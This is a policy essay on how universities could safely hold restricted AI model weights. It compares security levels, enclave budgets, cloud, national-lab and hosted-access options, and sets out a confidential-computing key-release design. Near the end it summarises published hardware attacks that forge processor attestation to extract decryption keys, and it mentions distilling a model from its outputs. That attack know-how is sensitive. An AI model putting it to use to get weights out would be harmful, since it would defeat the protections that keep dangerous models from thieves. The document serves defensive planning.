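The best candidates are the few university-run laboratories that already do classified work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. They have staff with security clearances and experience protecting secrets from foreign governments. They would still need the special hardware and limits on output, and most of a university's students and postdocs couldn't freely use the model.

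Even these laboratories can't meet SL5 for now. Thiergart and colleagues' draft calls for buildings based on US government standards for handling highly classified intelligence, with entrances that prevent one person from following another inside and shielded racks that block electronic signals. Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. They think a finished version of the sealed device in RAND's SL5 list, which doesn't exist yet, is probably several years away.

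### Whether AI companies do any better

A university might object, with some justification, that stewards ask for more security than they have themselves. In 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI lab whose security is designed to resist non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states. But the lab also limits how much data can leave employees' devices and requires several people to approve access to the most sensitive files, and a compliant university enclave may lack these defences.

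Even if each lab were as secure as the developer, sharing the weights would multiply the risk of a leak. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. If the developer keeps the only copy, the risk is 1%. If it also sends copies to 20 labs, the chance of at least one leak among the 21 copies is about 19%. To keep the total risk low, the labs would have to be more secure than the developer.

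The objection is more persuasive when the attacker is a state. Protecting the university's copy would achieve little if the state were certain to steal the developer's, but nobody can be certain of that, and a second copy gives the state another chance. Developers may also improve their security over the next few years, which would make a poorly protected university copy the easier target. If a developer's security is weak, the sensible response is to ask the developer to improve it before sending copies to anyone.

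### Whether a short lead justifies less protection

SL3 is excessive for some models that an open model will soon match. Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company needs about a year to reach SL3, and CASC says that building even an SP 800-171 environment on site takes at least a year. If a lab starts building for a model with a four-month lead over open models, anyone will be able to download an equivalent before the lab is ready. The steward could accept SL2 if the possible harm is limited. Otherwise, it should keep the weights and let researchers use the model on the steward's machines.

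A university can reuse a secure room, trained staff and tested procedures for the next restricted model. Whether meeting SL3 is worth the cost therefore depends on how many such models the university expects to hold over several years, not on how long any one model stays ahead.

The forecast could also be wrong. A steward can relax terms that were too strict once an equivalent open model is available, but it can't undo a leak caused by too little security. If a model could help someone cause mass casualties, the steward should therefore lower the required security level only after an open model has shown the same dangerous capability.

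## Choosing where the weights will run

A lab that can't protect a model on its own machines may still be able to study it elsewhere. Its researchers could use a university-wide secure enclave, rent cloud machines, go to a defence or national laboratory, or work on the steward's computers. The table compares these options for a 140-gigabyte model, except in the row about small models. The costs and delays are rough estimates.

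| Where the weights run | Protection | Cost to the university | Delay | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus secure enclave | SL2 with some extra work, SL3 with a lot more | About $660,000 a year for one server | A year or more to build, less to adapt | Almost anything, but users may be able to copy the file |
| Offline computer in a locked room | Strong against remote intruders; depends on searches and supervision for insiders | About $40,000 a year for a small model | A few months | Anything that fits on one machine |
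| Commercial cloud | Depends on how the university sets it up | Modest for occasional use, high for constant use | Weeks to months | Much the same as a campus enclave |
| Defence or national laboratory | The best chance of SL4 | Varies by project | Months, or longer if users need security clearances | Broad for approved staff, little for most students |
| Confidential computing on campus | Strong against remote intruders, weak against someone who can open the machine | A suitable server, a guarded room and reviewed software | Months or longer | Only what the approved program permits |
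| Steward's computers | The same as the steward's own copy | Usage fees, if any | Days or weeks once the service exists | Whatever the steward's interface permits |

Working on the steward's computers adds no new copy of the weights, so it should be the default. A lab that wants its own copy should first name the experiment it couldn't do there.

### Moving files off lab servers

Under a rule it corrected in October 2025, Washington University in St. Louis requires projects with new agreements for NIH's controlled-access data to store and analyse it at the university's central computing facility or another certified one. Labs that already keep such data on their own servers must move it when they renew their agreements.

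Departments with large clusters may seek certification for them but must pay for the work themselves. They must also hire an outside firm to find gaps in compliance, and show a university security officer that they have met the requirements before the university will attest to NIH.

The same rule would suit restricted weights. Professors can't keep antivirus software off a central machine, and the steward has one team to question instead of a dozen labs. But an intruder who takes over the facility's administrator accounts gets into every project there. A steward should therefore ask for a separate machine inside the facility, with its own accounts.

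### Building a campus enclave

According to CASC, building an enclave on site takes a year because the institution has to design it, buy equipment, install the security controls, write procedures and prepare researchers to use it. CASC members that adapted a health-records environment avoided much of that work. They were typically large research universities with heavy computing needs in genomics and generative AI.

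Even rich universities have needed more than a year. In COGR's webinar slides *Getting Ready* (2025), Johns Hopkins reports investing heavily in 2022 and 2023 and reaching substantial compliance with SP 800-171 by 2025. The University of Utah already had one enclave that met CMMC Level 2 and was planning another when it advertised for a contractor to help build and maintain them (University of Utah, 2025).

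The Johns Hopkins enclave blocks outside websites by default and sends most file transfers through a managed service. But the list of permitted sites includes GitHub, where anyone with an account can upload files, and the university relies on a rule against uploading data there, which a thief would ignore. An enclave for weights should block every site that accepts uploads.

### What one GPU enclave would cost

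CASC's cost figures are too low to use as a budget. It cites a COGR survey in which institutions with less than $100 million in research spending paid $12,500 for IT and $7,400 for preparation and training. Those figures exclude new research computers, and COGR expected "substantial" costs, particularly for institutions without an existing enclave.

CASC also cites federal estimates that a larger institution would pay $48,827 to assess itself and $117,768 for an outside assessment. It attributes these figures to the CMMC programme, but its footnote leads to a different proposed rule. The estimates cover the cost of assessing an enclave but not of building it. CASC separately warns that a fully isolated system could cost millions of dollars a year.

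A recent purchase gives a better idea of hardware prices. In December 2024 the University of Florida's trustees approved $24 million for 63 NVIDIA servers with eight GPUs each, including software and networking (University of Florida (2024)). That comes to about $381,000 per server. When the university unveiled the machine in October 2025, it put the purchase at $33 million, or about $524,000 per server (University of Florida (2025)). The higher figure is the safer estimate for a university buying a single server, since it is unlikely to get a better price than one buying 63.

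One such server has enough memory to fine-tune every parameter of a model with 70 billion parameters. Each GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, according to Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so eight have 1,464 gigabytes. A standard method of fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the direction in which to change it, and 12 for the training program's more precise running records. The total for 70 billion parameters is about 1,120 gigabytes, which leaves room for the training examples.

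The budget below covers five years. The server price comes from Florida and the assessment price from CASC's federal estimate. The other figures are assumptions that a university should replace with its own.

| Item | Calculation | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPU server | One, at Florida's later price | $525,000 |
| Storage, firewall, login and log servers, and work on the room | Bought once | $200,000 |
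| Electricity and cooling | $20,000 a year | $100,000 |
| Administrator, security engineer and compliance officer | Three people at $100,000 a year | $1,500,000 |
| Outside monitoring at night and on weekends | $100,000 a year | $500,000 |
| Outside assessments | Two at $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Attack tests | $50,000 a year | $250,000 |
| Total | | $3,315,000 |

The total is $663,000 a year, and the GPU server accounts for about a sixth of it. A university would save more by sharing the staff with other enclaves than by buying a cheaper server. With the 24-person team in RAND's SL3, the total would be nearly $2.8 million a year, which is consistent with CASC's warning.

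A small biology model needs much less. Suppose a lab spends $15,000 on an offline workstation, $35,000 on a secure room and $25,000 on tests, and pays for a quarter of one employee's time. Over five years that costs $200,000, or $40,000 a year. The lab would still need someone to supervise the room and check what people carry out of it.

### Renting cloud machines

A cloud company can supply a protected environment much faster than a university can build one, because it offers ready-made components and templates. CASC reports that cloud computing costs an estimated three to eight times as much as running the same work on site. It refers to several studies but lists only a 2020 conference paper, and the GPU market has changed a great deal since then.

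In the example budget, the GPU server and its electricity cost $625,000 over five years. At CASC's ratios, the same computing in the cloud would cost between $1.9 million and $5 million. If those ratios are for a machine in constant use, a lab that needs GPUs only occasionally would pay far less. At 20 hours a week, or 12% of the time, renting by the hour would cost slightly less than owning, even at eight times the price.

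The university would still need most of its staff if it used a cloud provider. According to CASC, a cloud provider supplies the infrastructure and attests to only some of the required controls. The university has to decide who gets an account, configure the machines, read the logs and respond to intrusions.

WashU decided that its own environments at Box, Microsoft, Amazon and Google did not comply with SP 800-171 and barred NIH's restricted data from all of them. The University of California, Riverside (UCR), however, offers researchers a cloud-based enclave that is designed to meet the standard and managed by its IT staff. A steward should therefore examine the university's setup rather than accept the provider's name as evidence of compliance.

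Large cloud companies usually guard their buildings better than a university guards a server room, but that doesn't stop an attacker who steals a cloud administrator's account from copying files from another country. The university should keep restricted weights in a cloud account that holds nothing else and has no connection to ordinary campus logins.

### Defence and national laboratories

Defence laboratories such as Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory largely operate apart from their universities' teaching departments, with their own buildings, networks and guards. A professor who wanted to study restricted weights there would usually need to join a project or work through one of the laboratory's employees. Classified areas are normally open only to people with US security clearances, which excludes most foreign students. Many research groups would therefore have to leave out some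 of the people doing the work.

Having such a laboratory doesn't make the rest of a university secure. Penn State has one, and it still settled allegations about its security under defence contracts.

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories have open supercomputers for outside scientists and classified systems for weapons work. Scientists usually apply for time on the open machines by submitting a proposal, a process that can take months. Some labs also have arrangements for sensitive data that isn't classified. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's CITADEL framework, for example, lets approved projects analyse health records on its supercomputers.

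At the most secure end, the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, announced in June that it had set up a cloud with Amazon Web Services for secret nuclear weapons information (NNSA, 2026). A government can therefore combine commercial technology with the strictest controls. A university can't simply rent this service, but a government could create a similar one for academics if it wanted them to study a model that needs SL4.

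### A national research computer

The United States is also expanding the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives academics computing power they couldn't afford themselves. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly run its new operations centre (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The centre will coordinate access to computing power, data and models (Klosowski, 2026, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*).

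In the programme's pilot, NIH and the Department of Energy led a branch for research on sensitive data, called NAIRR Secure. It would be a natural place to keep restricted weights, but an environment designed for health records would need much tighter limits on what users can take out.

A single copy at a national centre could serve 20 labs and would be much safer than a copy at each lab. If each copy again has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% when only the developer and the national centre hold copies, compared with about 19% when the developer and all 20 labs do.

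Klosowski, writing about hospital records and university computers, argues that institutions should keep control over whatever they contribute to shared projects. A steward would want the same control, including the power to shut down the national copy at any time.

### What pathogens and reactors show

Universities already run sites where a theft could endanger many people. Boston University and the University of Texas Medical Branch have laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level, to study viruses such as Ebola. About two dozen American universities have nuclear reactors for research and teaching.

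Universities that keep dangerous pathogens or run nuclear reactors must follow federal rules. A US laboratory that wants to keep the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, pass inspections, keep an inventory, and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks each person who will have access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects campus reactors.

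Even so, universities have made serious mistakes. A researcher at Texas A&M caught brucellosis in the laboratory in 2006, and the university broke the law by not reporting the infection. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended the university's work with listed pathogens the next year, and Texas A&M later paid $1 million. In 2005, student journalists working with ABC News visited campus reactors and found unlocked doors, unstaffed guard booths and tours that went up to some reactors.

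The US government tightened security at campus reactors. It also paid to convert most of those that ran on highly enriched uranium to a fuel that is hard to turn into a weapon. If a lab's research doesn't depend on a model's dangerous knowledge, a steward can similarly give the lab a version from which the developer has removed that knowledge.

Universities can run dangerous sites when a regulator sets requirements, inspects the sites and can close them. Nobody yet has that role for model weights. A steward can write inspections into a contract, but it can't order FBI checks or impose fines set by law.

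The comparison is also weaker because an intruder can steal weights remotely, copying a model in minutes and running it on rented computers. Someone has to enter a building to take reactor fuel, which is heavy and radioactive, and the police have time to respond. Pathogens are more like weights, since a thief can grow more from one vial, but the thief still has to get the vial out and needs a laboratory to use it.

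Gekker and colleagues suggest modelling the assessment of AI companies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, at least two of whom work full-time at each operating nuclear power plant. The commission inspects campus reactors only periodically. Under the power-plant standard, 20 labs with their own copies of the weights would need at least 40 resident inspectors, while a single national centre would need at least two.

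### Using the steward's computers

With hosted access, the university needs little more than secure accounts and laptops, and the steward can cut off a researcher within minutes. An intruder who takes over a researcher's account can use the model for a while but can't simply download it. Gekker and colleagues warn that an attacker could still train an imitation on the model's answers, so the steward should limit how many requests each user can make.

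The costs move to the steward, which has to pay for the servers and for staff to review the functions researchers ask for. A large AI company can afford this, but a university group that has built a dangerous biology model and become its steward may not be able to. The group might do better to place the model at a national centre.

Researchers have good reasons to object to hosted access. The steward may see their unpublished ideas in the logs, or refuse an experiment that could embarrass it. It may also replace the model before anyone can repeat a published result. The steward can reduce these problems by agreeing to keep a specific version available for several years, let an outside panel review refusals, and allow only its security staff to read the logs.

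Technology that completely hides researchers' questions from the steward is a poor choice for restricted weights, because the steward would have no way to notice someone using the model to plan an attack.

### How confidential computing releases a key

Confidential computing offers a way for a university to run a model without being able to read its weights. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrators can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for such a system. Pattern Labs, a security company, has since changed its name to Irregular. Applied to a university, the design would work like this:

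1. The steward encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the university. It keeps the key on its own key server.
2. The university's machine starts a program that the steward has approved, inside the protected area. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key, which never leaves the protected area, can unlock it.
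3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It puts the fingerprint and the public key into a statement and signs it with a secret built into the processor.
4. The program sends the signed statement to the steward's key server.
5. The key server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches an approved program. It should also reject hardware with known flaws.
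6. If everything matches, the server locks the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it back.
7. The program unlocks the key and decrypts the weights inside the protected area. When it passes them to the GPU, it encrypts them for the journey, and the GPU keeps them in its own protected memory.
8. Researchers send questions to the program and receive answers. The program has no function for saving the weights anywhere else.

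The steward has to control the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that another party running the server could use it to decrypt the weights if only software rules protect it. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but someone who stole the steward's cloud administrator account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. For SL4 and SL5, the key has to be created and kept inside the protected area, and that setup is harder to build.

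This design lets the steward revoke a university's access without relying on the university's promise to delete the file. The steward can refuse to release the key the next time the machine starts, and the university then has only an encrypted file it can't read. The steward could also have the program erase the key every night and request it again in the morning, so that a revocation takes effect within a day. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when someone needs it.

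An encrypted copy is still worth protecting, since a thief could store it until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. The steward also has to withdraw approval from old programs when it finds flaws in them. Otherwise, an attacker could run an outdated but still-approved version, obtain the key and use the flaw to extract the weights.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

All of this depends on the processor's signature, which someone with physical access to the server can forge. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed this in *TEE.fail* by attaching a device to a server's memory and observing the encrypted data in transit. From patterns in that data, they worked out a secret key that Intel's system uses to certify its processors. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier research, and the processors they attacked were fully updated.

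With that secret, they could sign statements for a machine that had no protection. They could also present a statement from another computer's NVIDIA GPU as their own. A key server that trusted these statements would have sent them the key.

Intel and AMD expect whoever runs the machine to guard it against such attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the weakness in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that fixing it requires changing the processor's encryption hardware. It also notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack.

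This is a serious problem for a university, because people who shouldn't be able to read the weights may have keys to the server room. The steward can release decryption keys only to specific machines in known locations, as some users of the technology have begun to do. That stops an attacker from buying a similar server and using it to forge attestations at home, but not from tampering with the approved server. The university would still need a locked room, cameras and a rule that nobody opens the machine alone.

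Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts a basic secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. A steward should reject such processors even if they report that their software is up to date.

Confidential computing is still useful as an extra layer of security. For example, it could have protected the weights from an ordinary user who exploited the Linux flaws of spring 2026 to gain root access to the host machine, as long as that user had no account inside the protected area. But on a campus, it can't replace physical security or make up for a lab's failure to meet SL3.

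### Experiments the hardware rules out

Speed isn't the main obstacle to using protected hardware. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Protection slowed well-configured models by about 1–3% when they answered questions and by 10–13% during training. At 13%, a ten-day training run would take a little over 11 days. With poor configurations, the slowdown was 30–40%. The tests measured only speed, not how secure the protection is.

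The restrictions on software matter more. If a student changes one line of an approved program, its fingerprint changes, and the key server will not release the key until the steward approves the new version. The steward could approve a general program that runs students' scripts beside the weights, but would have to limit the output as strictly as RAND suggests.

Some measurements are impossible in protected mode, even if the steward approves them. NVIDIA turns off detailed GPU profiling and restricts precise timers in this mode because both could reveal secrets. A researcher investigating why one part of a model runs slowly would have to work without the usual tools. Nobody can use an ordinary debugger to inspect the protected area's memory either.

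Researchers also couldn't take a fine-tuned model out of the protected area to open it in another program or merge it with a model in their own lab. They could fine-tune the model and examine its internal numbers only if the approved program included functions for this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave both out of their design. Gekker and colleagues observe that most work on confidential computing for AI still concerns running finished models, and that a large gap remains between demonstrations and systems ready for regular use. A lab that wants to study a model's inner workings this way would probably have to help build the software first.

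### Whether only rich universities could take part

The example enclave costs $663,000 a year. Johns Hopkins spent $3.3 billion of federal research money in 2023, so the enclave would cost it about 0.02% of that. Chapman University, a smaller institution in California, spent about $10 million, so the enclave would cost it almost 7%. Chapman's presenter at the same COGR webinar, using a list from Microsoft's Copilot, pointed out that a university needs the same infrastructure for 2, 20 or 200 projects. The example enclave would cost each project about $330,000 a year if two projects shared it, and about $33,000 if 20 did.

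University computing chiefs have the same worry about CMMC. *CIO Perspectives on Research Data Security and CMMC Compliance* (Perlowski, 2025) quotes one who fears that "only the largest research institutions are going to be able to play". Four of them discussed the problem at a webinar that November, which ended with a call for universities to develop a shared CMMC-compliant cloud.

If only rich universities could study restricted models, a small group of institutions would decide which dangers to look for. The best specialist on a particular toxin may work at a university that can't afford an enclave. But a steward shouldn't lower its requirements for a poorer university, because a leak there would do as much harm as one anywhere else.

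Sharing an enclave is a better option. CASC says some institutions already subscribe to another university's enclave. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is setting up state and regional hubs to give more researchers access to computing for AI, and a secure section would be easier to include now than to add later. NSF has also given three universities $5 million to develop shared tools for protecting data, as Quintana reports in *The U joins two other universities on $5M NSF grant*. The same amount would pay to run the example enclave for about seven and a half years.

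If ten universities shared the example enclave and each named three users, each university would pay about $66,000 a year, and the steward would have one extra copy of the weights to worry about instead of ten. The 30 users would also fit within RAND's SL3 limit of 50 people with direct access. They would need to take turns on the server, and the universities would have to agree in advance on who can shut it down.
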